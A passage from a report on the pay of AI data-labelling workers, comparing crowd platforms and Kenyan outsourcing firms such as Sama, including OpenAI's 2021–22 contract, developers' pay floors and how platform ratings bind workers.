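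Workers may have remembered their earnings too favourably. The two samples also differed, since half of the people in the log had recorded only about six hours of work or less, and many were probably beginners. Effective pay could be even lower than the log-based estimates, because none of the methods counted the time if a worker spent ten minutes looking for the next task, and the plugin recorded whether the client approved or rejected the work for only 30% of tasks. Nobody seems to have collected a comparable log from workers in developing countries, so we don't know whether the ILO's figures for them are too high by a similar amount.

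### Newer surveys from Egypt and Latin America

For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) collected 639 complete questionnaires in 2024 from workers on Microworkers and Clickworker. The workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the national average of $1.01. Their monthly income averaged only $58.76, against a minimum wage of about $147, because they spent just 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. Dividing the monthly income by those hours gives about $1.10 an hour, which suggests that the $1.22 figure covers all time on the platform, not only paid tasks.

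Raymond and colleagues conclude that pay has stagnated since the ILO's survey, but they treat the survey's global average of $4.43, which counted only paid hours, as the average for developing countries. A better comparison is the ILO's 2017 figure for Africa, $1.33, which is close to the Egyptian figure before adjusting for inflation.

The average also doesn't show that nearly half of those who answered the question had earned less than $30 in the previous month. Even these small earnings could be hard to collect. One worker described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release a payment to PayPal, and then until the start of the next month for the money to reach a card.

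The ILO surveyed more than a thousand online workers in 21 Latin American and Caribbean countries for a report published in April 2025. Their median income was $2.57 an hour and the mean was $5.48. These figures are higher than the 2017 figures for microtasks, but they don't show that labellers' pay rose, because the survey included programmers and graphic designers as well as people who tag data. This mixture probably also explains the wide gap between the mean and the median.

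### The case that the pay is good

O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro (2021) argue in *Crowdwork for Young People* that two dollars an hour is very little in California but more than many employees earn in India. They analysed answers to the ILO's 2015 survey from 999 workers in 47 countries. Crowd workers outside the United States earned an average of $1.95 an hour, counting unpaid time, while employees in lower-income and lower-middle-income countries earned $0.80.

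They also tested whether crowd workers earned more in countries with higher wages. After allowing for hours, experience and other characteristics, they found no significant link, except that Americans on Mechanical Turk earned much more than everyone else. They concluded that crowd work has a single global price. If so, workers benefit most where the cost of living is low. However, the 2015 survey covered only Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, and the 2017 regional averages from the five platforms fit this conclusion less well.

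O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro estimated that a crowd worker earning $1.95 an hour full time would make at least twice the average salary in Indonesia, India and Pakistan. But outside the United States, people who worked over 30 hours a week averaged $1.06 an hour, compared with $3.11 for those who worked under 15 hours. This may be because well-paid tasks are scarce, so people who need more hours have to fill them with lower-paid ones.

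This makes a large difference to the estimate. A 48-hour week is about 208 hours a month, which would earn a worker $406 at $1.95 an hour but only $220 at $1.06. Full-time crowd work would pay more than India's average monthly salary of $172 at either rate, but more than twice as much only at the higher one.

The survey also left out beginners. It included only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Mechanical Turk or whom CrowdFlower had classed as quality workers. Workers with more than a year's experience earned about 21% more than those with less than six months, so average earnings among everyone who tried crowd work were probably lower than the survey found.

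Many workers thought the pay was good. In the least developed countries in the survey, 39% of workers in their twenties had chosen crowd work because it paid better than their alternatives, and 62% thought the pay was fair, compared with 9% and 31% in the most developed countries. A Venezuelan worker told the ILO that their father, an oil company engineer, and their mother, a teacher, together made about 85 a month. If the 85 was in dollars, even the median wage on Microworkers would have added substantially to that household's income.

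### Testing the World Bank's calculation

The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* suggests that workers in poorer countries may earn more than the minimum wage from microwork, its term for small online tasks. The researchers surveyed over a thousand workers on one large platform and collected the public earnings records of more than 4,200 workers, who may not have included those surveyed.

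The researchers divided each country's hourly minimum wage by the average payment per task there to calculate how many tasks a worker would have to complete in an hour to earn that wage. The global average payment was below $0.15 per task, and over 90% of tasks took about ten minutes or less. The researchers judged that workers in many countries could complete enough tasks to earn the minimum wage, but they did not observe anyone's hourly earnings.

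The result depends heavily on the length of the tasks and the gaps between them. If p is the payment, t the minutes spent on a task and s the minutes before the next one, effective hourly pay is 60p/(t + s). At $0.15 a task, some possible values are:

| Minutes on each task | Minutes between tasks | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $0.90 |
| 10 | 2 | $0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | $3.00 |
| 3 | 2 | $1.80 |
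| 1 | 0 | $9.00 |
| 1 | 2 | $3.00 |

At $0.15 each, ten-minute tasks therefore yield $0.90 an hour, and only if the next task is always ready. Hourly earnings could be higher, because most tasks may be much shorter than ten minutes, or lower, because $0.15 is more than the global average and payments in the United States were at least three times those in Bangladesh. Short tasks make microwork look lucrative, but they are also the most affected by time spent searching for the next task. A two-minute search cuts hourly pay by two-thirds for a one-minute task, but only by a sixth for a ten-minute one.

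Even at $0.90 an hour, a worker would earn $187 in a 208-hour month. That is more than the 2015 monthly minimum wage in India ($66) and Pakistan ($129), but less than in Brazil ($220) and Colombia ($270), according to figures that O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro collected. The comparison is rough because those wages are some years older than the World Bank's data, but it supports the claim that microwork may pay more than the minimum wage in some poor countries.

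Workers may not be able to find 208 hours of work. In the ILO's 2017 survey, 58% of workers said they were not doing more crowd work because there were too few tasks. Most of the World Bank's respondents spent less than ten hours a week on microwork and earned under a quarter of their income from it. The World Bank recommends microwork as a second job rather than a permanent solution to unemployment.

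Two further details weaken the World Bank's conclusion. It cites O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro for evidence on hourly pay, so the two studies do not independently support the favourable view. The platform also offered many tasks unrelated to AI, such as bringing visitors to websites, and data annotation was among the types of task with the lowest estimated payments.

### Which wage to compare it with

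An Egyptian worker on $1.22 an hour earns about a sixth of the US federal minimum wage. This comparison helps in judging an American client because it shows roughly what the client might pay for the same work at home. It is a weaker guide to the worker's standard of living, since a dollar buys more in Egypt than in the United States. When Berg and colleagues adjusted for prices, the median Indian and American workers on Mechanical Turk earned almost the same, and the Indian average was 1.3 times the American one. The Americans still earned 36% more than Indians with similar characteristics who did similar tasks.

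The Egyptian worker does well compared with the local minimum wage, which is about $0.71 an hour if $147 a month pays for 208 hours. The World Bank's figure of $0.90 an hour would also exceed that minimum, but it would fall to $0.68 after adding the ILO's figure of 20 unpaid minutes for each paid hour. However, minimum wages are an uneven standard. The lowest in Bangladesh was $19 a month in 2015, and few people would call a job well paid just because it paid more than that. Where employers often ignore the law, many people may also earn less than the official minimum.

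A living wage is pay for a standard working week that covers a basic but decent standard of living for a worker and dependants in a given place. None of these studies calculated a living wage for each country and compared it with crowd workers' pay. Such a comparison would have to account for how many hours of work people can find. If a decent life cost a hypothetical $300 a month, someone with 208 hours of work would need $1.44 an hour, but someone who could find only 53 hours, about the monthly average in the Egyptian survey, would need $5.66. In the ILO's 2017 survey, 42% of crowd workers in Africa lived in households whose total income did not cover basic needs.

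Economists often prefer to compare a job's pay with what the worker could earn in their next best job. On this measure, the ILO found that Indian microtask workers earned 64% less than similar people doing similar work in the ordinary labour market. O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro, by contrast, found that Indian crowd workers could earn twice the average salary. The findings probably differ mainly because Indian crowd workers are much better educated than the average worker, so they could also earn more than average in other jobs. More than 90% of the Indians in the 2015 survey had a degree or similar qualification, compared with 11% of Indians of the same age.

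O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro acknowledge this problem in an appendix, where they note that crowd workers in poorer countries probably come from relatively well-off families and are not the kind of people who earn a minimum wage. Their comparison with minimum wages would describe workers' real alternatives only if everyone had access to the platforms.

The next best job also varies from person to person. An engineer in Delhi might be able to get an office job, while a parent who cannot leave home might have no other paid work. A worker in Kenya might do the same labelling for an outsourcing firm. Pay can be higher than in the next best job, and so make a worker better off, without being fair, because a client with the power to set wages only has to offer slightly more than that job pays.

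The next best use of a worker's time is the right comparison when the worker is deciding whether to take a task, but it is too low a standard for an AI developer setting pay, because the developer could offer less to workers with worse alternatives. A living wage is a better standard for setting pay, provided that the developer also pays for otherwise unpaid time or guarantees enough hours.

### Who answers the surveys

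The ILO's microtask surveys, the World Bank's platform survey and the Egyptian survey all recruited workers by posting the questionnaire as a task on the platforms. Like Fairwork's survey, they leave out people who have quit, and if many of them quit over low pay, the averages are too high. People who spend more time on a platform are also more likely to see the questionnaire. But workers with plenty of well-paid tasks may ignore it, which would make the averages too low. Without information on the people who did not answer, we can't tell which effect is larger.

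The World Bank's platform survey was in English, and its researchers warn that it may overlook people who do not speak English. They also set quotas for each region to include workers from all of them, so the sample's mix of countries differs from the platform's.

Regional averages can hide large differences between countries. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2022) used more than 11,000 responses from workers in ten countries on Appen, formerly CrowdFlower, and found that the importance of microtask income varied greatly between countries. The make-up of the workforce was largely stable across samples from different dates, which is mildly reassuring about such surveys, although each sample may have missed the same sorts of people.

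Researchers can recruit workers outside the platforms. For a report on online gig work, the World Bank surveyed internet users in 17 countries with random domain intercept technology, which shows a questionnaire to people who land on disused or mistyped web addresses. It used the results to help estimate that there are about 156 million microworkers in the world. A survey that recruited people this way and then logged their hours would give a more reliable figure for effective pay than any study so far.

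## Does contracted labelling pay better than crowd work?

In Kenya in 2022, contracted labellers and workers on microtask platforms both earned a little over a dollar an hour on average. But pay was more even in the outsourcing firms, so the typical contracted labeller earned more than the typical platform worker. Most of the evidence published since then also comes from Kenya, and much of it concerns one firm, Sama.

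### The Kenyan survey

The closest direct comparison is in *What if decent work was universal?*, by Rani, Muhindi and other ILO and Kenyan researchers. It describes a survey of 260 workers, some on microtask platforms and some in outsourcing firms. Nearly all of them did AI-related tasks, and about half had a degree.

| Kenya, 2022 | Microtask platforms | Outsourcing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hourly pay | $1.3 ($1.1 with unpaid time) | $1.1 |
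| Median hourly pay | $0.8 | $1.1 |
| Mean for women | $1.2 | $1.1 |
| Mean for men | $0.95 | $1.2 |
| Share for whom this work was the main income | 67% | 93% |

Half the platform workers earned 80 cents an hour or less, and a better-paid minority raised the mean. In the firms, the mean and median were the same, which is consistent with most workers earning similar wages. The typical contracted labeller therefore earned about 40% more than the typical platform worker, but the published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be from about 25% to 50%.

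Pay in the firms also depended less on the task. Contracted labellers earned similar amounts whatever their main task was. Platform workers averaged $1.1 an hour for transcription but only $0.7 for content moderation, which was the lowest-paid task and the closest to safety-relevant labelling.

Hourly pay doesn't show how many hours of work a person can get. About 80% of the workers said a lack of tasks limited how much platform work they could do. Some outsourcing contracts include benefits, whereas platform workers typically get none. Labour organisers told Bot Populi (2026) that many data workers pay for their own laptop, electricity and internet connection. As a result, 80 cents earned at home may be worth less than 80 cents earned in an office.

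The survey compared people at one point in time, so it shows that wages in the firms varied little between workers, but not whether those wages were secure. A contracted labeller can earn the same amount every month and still lose that income when the contract ends.

### Later evidence on Kenyan pay

Fairwork first assessed Sama in 2023, at the firm's invitation. Sama scored zero out of ten, then five after it made or promised 24 changes. In a follow-up, *AI Supply Chain Assessment: Sama*, Fairwork (2025) gave the firm a score of three.

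Sama took part in the follow-up but did not let the researchers visit its offices or survey its whole workforce. They instead interviewed 32 people found through unions, worker organisations and social media, and did not aim for a representative sample. Sama has about a hundred times as many workers in Kenya and Uganda, and people who answer a public call may be unhappier than their colleagues. The researchers award points only where they find enough evidence, so a missing point does not prove that a firm breaks the standard.

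Sama did get the point for paying at least the minimum wage. In August 2025 it raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by about 2%, to KES 30,805 (roughly $238). For someone who works 22 nine-hour shifts a month, that is about $1.20 an hour, close to what the ILO researchers found in outsourcing firms three years earlier.

Actual hourly pay may be lower. Workers told Fairwork that correcting tasks, meeting targets and attending compulsory meetings could fall outside their paid hours. Ten unpaid hours a month would cut hourly pay from $1.20 to about $1.15. When Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy to count these activities as paid time, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as sufficient evidence for the minimum-wage point. The interviews took place before the change, so they can't show whether workers are now paid for this time.

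Benching could cost a worker much more. Benched workers at Sama wait between contracts for a possible renewal, without wages or benefits. Someone on the lowest salary who was benched for two months of the year would average about KES 25,700 a month.

Sama lost the living-wage point it had won in 2023. The firm says it follows the Anker method, which estimates a living wage from local costs. But it left out the cost of food for dependants, and food is usually a poor household's largest expense. Sama's salaries were below independent estimates that included dependants.

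Fairwork's 2025 ratings of online platforms gave nine platforms two points or fewer and three platforms eight points. Sama's three points would put it just above the lowest nine and far behind the best. The comparison is loose because Fairwork uses a different set of principles to rate AI outsourcing companies.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a smaller survey that covers workers beyond Sama. WageIndicator, which collects wage data, and the Data Labelers Association gathered 57 responses from Kenyan data workers during the layoffs that followed the end of Meta's contract with Sama.

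Kenya has no minimum wage for data labelling, so WageIndicator compared labellers' pay with the minimum wage for similar jobs. After adjusting for working hours, it found that 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least that much. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", an estimate of what a self-employed person needs to cover living expenses and the costs of the work, such as internet and insurance. The Living Tariff suits freelancers better than contracted labellers, whose firm may provide the desk and the computer.

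Women had earned an average of about KES 21,850 from their main platform or firm in the previous month, and men about KES 26,100. Both figures are below Sama's lowest salary, but they leave out second jobs and include people who worked few hours. Shorter hours may also explain why women earned less over the month even though more of them cleared the hourly minimum. With so few respondents, the gap between 94% and 72% amounts to about six people.

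WageIndicator's figures combine platform workers and contracted labellers, so they do not show which group earns more. Together with Fairwork's assessment, they suggest that Kenyan labellers usually earn more than a legal minimum but less than a living wage.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama in Kenya. It wanted labelled examples of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to train a model to detect them. OpenAI later built the detector into ChatGPT, and the work also helped it remove toxic text from training data.

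*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo's (2023) investigation for *Time*, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, at a price of $12.50 an hour. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each type of content.

Most were junior labellers on a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170. They also received about $70 a month because the material was so explicit, and could earn commission for speed and accuracy. Quality analysts, who checked the labels, earned more. Sama disputed the pay figures and gave a higher range, but would not say which jobs paid the most.

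| Worker or source of figure | Hourly pay after tax | Share of the $12.50 price |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labeller, minimum | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| Junior labeller, all targets exceeded | $1.44 | 11.5% |
| Quality analyst, all targets met | $2.00 | 16.0% |
| Sama's lowest figure | $1.46 | 11.7% |
| Sama's highest figure | $3.74 | 29.9% |

On Perrigo's figures, a worker took home between a ninth and a sixth of the hourly price. The rest covered tax and other costs as well as any profit. Sama said the price covered infrastructure, and the salaries and benefits of labellers, analysts and team leaders. If one analyst on $2 an hour checked the work of five junior labellers, for example, the analyst's take-home pay would add 40 cents to the cost of each labeller's hour. Without a breakdown of Sama's costs, nobody outside the firm can tell how much it kept.

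The totals suggest that the hourly comparison is uncertain. OpenAI said the final value of the contracts was about $150,000, which would pay for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Three dozen people working full time would complete those hours in about seven weeks, but the project lasted around four months. Some of them may have worked on it for only part of that time, or Sama may have billed for fewer hours than its staff worked. In the second case, the workers' combined share of the price was higher than the table implies.

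Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A junior labeller on the minimum took home about $11.90 a shift, which is 17 cents a passage at 70 a shift and 5 cents at 250. Perrigo describes the whole job as tens of thousands of passages. That fits Sama's figure better, since 12,000 hours of work at 150 a shift would have produced 200,000 labels, though several people may have labelled each passage.

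The pay was ordinary or slightly better by Kenyan standards. It was above the $1.1 average that the ILO researchers found in outsourcing firms, but junior labellers took home less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. That comparison slightly understates the labellers' pay, because their take-home pay is after tax and minimum wages are normally stated before tax.

Pay is also only part of the comparison, because all four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that workers could see therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that there would be a limit on their exposure to explicit material.

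OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for wages, but the price OpenAI paid could have covered higher ones. Doubling a junior labeller's minimum take-home pay would have cost another $1.32 an hour before tax, about 11% of what OpenAI was paying.

The arrangement between Sama and OpenAI ended early. In February 2022 Sama started a pilot for a different OpenAI project and delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after work began. Sama also said it stopped the pilot and cancelled its other work for OpenAI as soon as its staff in East Africa raised concerns. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and it blamed a miscommunication.

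Sama's managers gave employees another reason, which was *Time*'s 14 February investigation into the firm's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm was winding down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have played a part.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Most of the team moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, which had made up 29% of a junior labeller's pay before commission. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the project was "a way to provide for our families". In 2023 Sama stopped all text labelling and content moderation, so Fairwork's 2025 findings are about a firm that no longer did this kind of work.

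### Rates on managed platforms

Managed platforms advertise much higher rates than Sama's, at least for specialists. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, found that Outlier listed work at $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or computer coding in Spanish. Remotasks, which Scale AI also owns, reportedly paid around one US cent for tasks that could take several hours. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms, earned between 5 and 25 cents a task.

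Payments per task are hard to compare with a wage. To match the Kenyan outsourcing average of $1.1 an hour, Fuentes would need to finish 22 tasks an hour at 5 cents each, but only four or five at 25 cents. An official of the Data Labelers Association told WageIndicator about a platform offering $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. A worker there would need to finish about one task a second to earn $1.1 an hour.

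Even an hourly rate can overstate what workers earn if some of their time is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch interviewed a man in Britain who trained AI systems for $15 an hour, just above the national minimum wage at the time. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour, below the minimum. The same share of unpaid time would reduce a $30 rate to $22.50, still a very good wage in most developing countries. A managed platform may therefore pay far better than an outsourcing firm for specialists who can get regular work. For other workers, the reported payments vary too much, and too rarely include the hours worked, to calculate a useful average.

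Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equalled or exceeded the minimum wage in every country where it operated. That claim is hard to reconcile with a payment of one cent for several hours' work. It is also hard to check in Kenya, where minimum wages vary by occupation and none covers labelling. Appen promises less in its *Crowd Code of Ethics*, saying only that it will "strive to provide above minimum wage compensation".

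### Developers' pay floors

A few technology companies have set minimum rates for people who work for their suppliers. The best-documented ones apply in the United States.

Facebook (2019) promised content reviewers at least $22 an hour in San Francisco, New York and Washington. The promise covered its suppliers' employees, so Facebook could evidently use its contracts to set minimum pay for them. It said it was working on similar standards for other countries. Three years later, *Time* reported that Sama's moderators in Nairobi were earning as little as $1.50 an hour for reviewing Facebook content. Facebook said it required suppliers to provide "industry-leading pay", but a supplier in Nairobi could meet that requirement while paying a small fraction of $22 an hour.

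Google's standard, issued in 2019, set a minimum of $15 an hour for workers in the United States. According to VICE's *The Invisible Workers Who Train Google's Algorithm Fought for $15/Hr and Won*, Google expected suppliers to comply by January 2020. Yet people who rated Google's results for a supplier called RaterLabs had been earning as little as $10. *Google Contractors Get a Raise* describes a union campaign that raised pay for about 5,000 workers, first to at least $14 and then to $15. These workers did not receive the published minimum until they organised, even though they lived in the same country as the client.

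Anthropic's public commitment applies more widely but is less exact. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and are committed to safe workplace practices "regardless of location". "Regardless of location" clearly applies to safety, but it's unclear whether it also applies to pay. Suppliers of crowd work must meet the minimum expectations in Anthropic's wellbeing standards but need only consider its best practices. The assessors found that Anthropic had disclosed substantial information about these protections but none about pay, so an outsider can't calculate what a labeller in Nairobi should receive.

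Any pay floor also has to specify whether it applies to what the developer pays or what the worker receives. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, not far below Google's American minimum, but the workers took home $1.32 to $2. If a developer paid a supplier $15 an hour and the worker received the same share, the worker would get between about $1.60 and $2.40. A worker representative told Bot Populi of a similar gap, with the client billed $10 and the worker receiving $2. Data workers in the same article blamed chains of subcontractors, each of which takes a cut.

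A pay floor would be more likely to reach the worker if it applied to pay after the supplier's deductions and to all hours worked, and if the developer could inspect payslips. Partnership on AI (2022), whose members include OpenAI, recommends part of this in its guidelines on data work. It bases pay on the living wage where the worker lives, and counts the time spent on instructions, training and reviewing answers. If the living wage is $2 an hour and a task takes five minutes, plus one minute for reading and checking, the worker can finish ten an hour, so each should pay 20 cents. Without the extra minute, the rate would be about 17 cents.

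A local living wage leaves large pay differences between countries. Paying everybody the same dollar rate would remove them, but it would also remove much of a developer's reason to hire in Kenya, and some labellers there might lose their work. A local standard avoids this while still ruling out wages that are too low to live on. Its weakness is that the figure can depend heavily on how it is calculated, as Sama's treatment of food for dependants shows.

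### What a job at Sama did to income

Wages alone do not show whether an outsourcing job makes people better off, because the people who get such jobs might have done well anyway. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, addressed this by assigning applicants at random. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* dates the trial to 2016 to 2020, when Sama was still widely known as Samasource.

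The 1,115 participants were applicants to a ten-day course in digital work that Sama ran for young people on low incomes. The researchers offered 286 of them the course alone and 548 the course plus a referral for a job at Sama. The other 281 were offered neither. Jobs at Sama mostly involved labelling images and other data for clients such as Google and Walmart. The jobs paid an average of $301 a month including benefits, about two and a half times the formal minimum wage.

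About two and a half years after enrolling, people in the group with job referrals were earning 37% more than the control group, a gain of nearly 5,000 shillings a month over the control group's average of 13,440. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, and they had more savings and were more satisfied with their lives.

They also worked 22% more hours. Dividing 1.37 by 1.22 gives 1.12, so their average earnings per hour were only about 12% higher than the control group's. Most of the gain came from having more work. This fits the ILO researchers' survey, in which average pay was similar for the two kinds of labelling but many people could not find enough tasks on platforms.

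The 37% understates how much the job raised the earnings of those who got it, because only half of the people with referrals ever worked at Sama. If the referral made no difference to the rest, those who worked there gained roughly 10,000 shillings a month each, about three-quarters of the control group's average.

Women with job referrals earned 60% more than women in the control group, compared with 26% for men. The pandemic reached Kenya during the final survey, and the control group's income fell sharply while Sama's staff carried on from home. But the gain in earnings was similar among people interviewed before the pandemic arrived.

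Training without a referral did little, so the course alone was evidently not what raised incomes in the group with referrals. After 16 months, the training-only group was doing no better than the control group and did worse on one measure of earnings, perhaps because people were holding out for digital jobs they could not get. Men's earnings later recovered as they found work in other industries, but women's did not.

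The trial compared working for Sama with whatever applicants would otherwise have done, and 30% of the control group had no work at the end. The trial is good evidence that an outsourcing job can be much better than a poor young person's alternatives in Nairobi, but it did not compare such a job with crowd work. The results may not hold for the graduates who made up half of the ILO researchers' sample, since they may have better alternatives. The jobs were also unlike the later project for OpenAI, which exposed workers to descriptions of abuse every day.

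People who had left Sama by the final survey still earned considerably more than those who had never worked there. Atkin and colleagues think working at Sama helped these people in later jobs. Sama's hiring choices may explain some of the difference, since the researchers randomised who was referred, not who was hired.

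## Why do crowd workers depend on platforms and their ratings?

A platform keeps the record of a crowd worker's past work, and clients use it to decide who may do their next tasks. Workers cannot take this record to another platform, so leaving means starting again as a beginner. Many also need the money, but that is a different kind of dependence, and a worker can have either one without the other. For example, a student who earns only pocket money may still have an excellent rating that would be painful to lose.

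### What a rejection costs

When a client on Mechanical Turk rejected a worker's task, the worker lost the payment and their approval rating fell. Clients could require workers to have a minimum rating and a minimum number of approved tasks, so one client's rejections could shut a worker out of other clients' tasks.

Suppose the better-paid tasks require a rating of 95%. A worker has submitted 1,000 tasks and clients have accepted 970 of them, so the rating is 97%. Another client then rejects a batch of 50 tasks because of a mistake in its own instructions. The worker now has 970 acceptances out of 1,050, or 92.4%, and can no longer take the better-paid tasks.

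A rating of 95% allows one rejection for every 19 acceptances. A worker with A accepted tasks and R rejected ones therefore needs this many more acceptances to get back to 95%:

19R - A

Here R is 80 and A is 970, so the worker needs 550. The same 50 rejections affect people with shorter or longer records very differently:

| Tasks submitted before | Rating before | Rating after 50 rejections | Acceptances needed to reach 95% |
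|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 64.7% | 910 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 92.4% | 550 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 96.5% | None |

The figure of 550 tasks assumes that clients reject nothing else. If they continue to reject 3% of the worker's tasks, recovery takes 1,375 tasks. If the better tasks pay 10 cents each and those still open to the worker pay 6, the client withheld $5 for the 50 rejected tasks, and the lower rate during recovery costs the worker about $53 more.

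One bad client does little harm to the rating of a worker who has completed 10,000 tasks. That worker has a strong reason to stay, because on a new platform they would be as exposed as any beginner. When Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in September 2026, everyone who had built up such a record there lost this protection.

Clients sometimes reject good work. *Taking A HIT* (2016) analysed 437 comments that workers posted about Mechanical Turk's participation agreement, and found that unfair rejections could come from badly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors or malicious clients. Workers quoted in *What's Fair* worried about clients who systematically rejected honest work to get it free. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so these complaints don't show how common unfair rejection was.

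*Taking A HIT* reports that workers protected themselves by choosing low-risk tasks and avoiding new clients as well as known bad ones. This was sensible, but it meant turning down some work that would have paid.

### What a good record is worth

Ratings can also help workers, particularly those whose clients live in another country. A client in Ohio may not know what a diploma from a college in Cebu is worth, but can easily understand that five earlier clients were satisfied. Ratings can therefore help workers find foreign clients who can't judge their other credentials, but the first rating is hard to get.

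In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) hired applicants at random to measure the effect of a worker's first review. The experiment ran in 2010 on oDesk, a freelance marketplace that later became Upwork. About 80% of oDesk's clients were in the United States. Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs copying census records into a spreadsheet, and 3,767 people applied asking for $3 an hour or less. Of these, 63% were in the Philippines and fewer than 3% were in the United States.

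Pallais offered jobs to 952 applicants and left the other 2,815 as a control group. Those who did the work received a public score from one to five, based on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and attention to the instructions. Half the people hired could get only a bland comment, "It was a pleasure working with" followed by their name. The other half could get a detailed comment on their performance if they scored at least four.

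Among applicants who had never had a job on oDesk, the review made a large difference over the next two months:

| Applicants with no earlier oDesk job | Found other work on oDesk | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 12% | about $10 |
| Hired, with a bland comment | 30% | about $27 |

A first review improved beginners' chances of finding work and almost tripled their earnings. But the gain was only about $17, and seven in ten of these workers still found no other job.

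The timing suggests that the review itself helped the people Pallais hired get more work. Clients could see that someone had been hired as soon as the job began, but could not see the score until nine to eleven days later. During the week of the job, those hired were no more likely than the control group to get work from other clients, but they were more likely to in the week after their scores appeared. Ten hours of copying census records is also unlikely to have taught them much.

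For people who had already worked on oDesk, another good score with a bland comment made no significant difference. One more high score added little because most scores were already high. Before the experiment, 64% of low-wage data-entry workers had a score of exactly five. Detailed comments were more useful to experienced workers than bland ones. Those who received detailed comments earned $187 on average, compared with $101 for those who received bland comments.

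Detailed comments could also hurt workers' earnings. Among workers who scored four or five, a comment showing that they had missed the deadline reduced their earnings over two months by $35 on average, while one showing that they had met it increased them by $24. High scorers with bland comments earned $54 on average. More information therefore helped good workers partly at the expense of less punctual ones.

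In the types of work that Pallais's experiment affected most, total employment rose and average wages fell, compared with the types it affected less. The workers Pallais hired therefore do not seem to have simply taken jobs from others. Pallais estimated that the benefits to the market as a whole outweighed the costs. These market-wide results are less certain than the effect on the hired workers, because Pallais did not randomise which types of work were affected.

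The experiment also helps explain why workers depend on platforms. Clients have little reason to pay to try out a beginner if rival clients can then hire the same person based on the review. Too few beginners therefore get a chance, and those who get one earn reviews that are hard to replace. They could leave a platform more easily if they could take their reviews to another one.

### Ratings in place of a supervisor

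Freelance platforms use ratings to do some of a manager's work. In *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019) call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, score or discipline workers. They interviewed 107 workers in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam, and surveyed 679 in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. All of these workers used one of two large platforms, for jobs ranging from data entry and transcription to programming.

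The two platforms tried to monitor workers by counting keystrokes and taking screenshots, but workers found this easy to evade. A Kenyan worker noticed that the system took one screenshot every ten minutes, which left nine minutes for other things. A worker in the Philippines watched YouTube on a second screen. Some workers welcomed the monitoring because the platform guaranteed payment for the hours it recorded.

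Clients scored workers at the end of each job, and the platform's software placed workers with better scores higher in its search results. Those with low scores could keep their accounts, but they got less work. Workers could do a job however they liked as long as the client was happy with the result, and 74% of those surveyed said they could choose or change their methods.

The work was still hard despite this freedom. In the survey, 54% said they had to work very fast, 60% had tight deadlines and 54% lost sleep. Most clients were in richer countries and wanted answers during their own working day. A Kenyan transcriber said that a freelancer needed about ten clients to feel secure, but might then not be able to satisfy them all.

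Workers also faced heavy competition. One Nigerian worker described seeing 50 proposals for a job almost as soon as the client had posted it. More than half of the people surveyed said there was not enough work, and 44% felt easily replaceable. Respondents spent an average of 16 hours a week looking for jobs, or 39% of their total time on the platforms.

Even among people doing low-skilled work, those at the 90th percentile of income earned 19 times as much per week as those at the 10th. Based on their interviews, Wood and colleagues attribute much of this gap to reputation, since work went to people whom clients knew and the software ranked highly. Some of the gap must also come from differences in hours worked, because these are weekly incomes. Unlike Pallais, Wood and colleagues did not vary anyone's rating at random, so they can't say how much of the gap a better rating would have closed.

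Their sample also leaves out the people whom ratings hurt most. The survey was open only to workers who had completed a job in the previous two months and at least five projects or five hours of work in total. Most of the beginners in Pallais's control group would not have qualified.

Mechanical Turk used ratings more crudely than freelance sites do. Freelance clients compare applicants and can read a comment that explains a low score. On Mechanical Turk, a client set a minimum approval rating and the software applied it to everyone, so a worker just below it had no chance to explain. Pallais's results are therefore a better guide to the labellers OpenAI and Anthropic found on Upwork than to the much larger group Anthropic found on Mechanical Turk.

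### How many people depend on the income?

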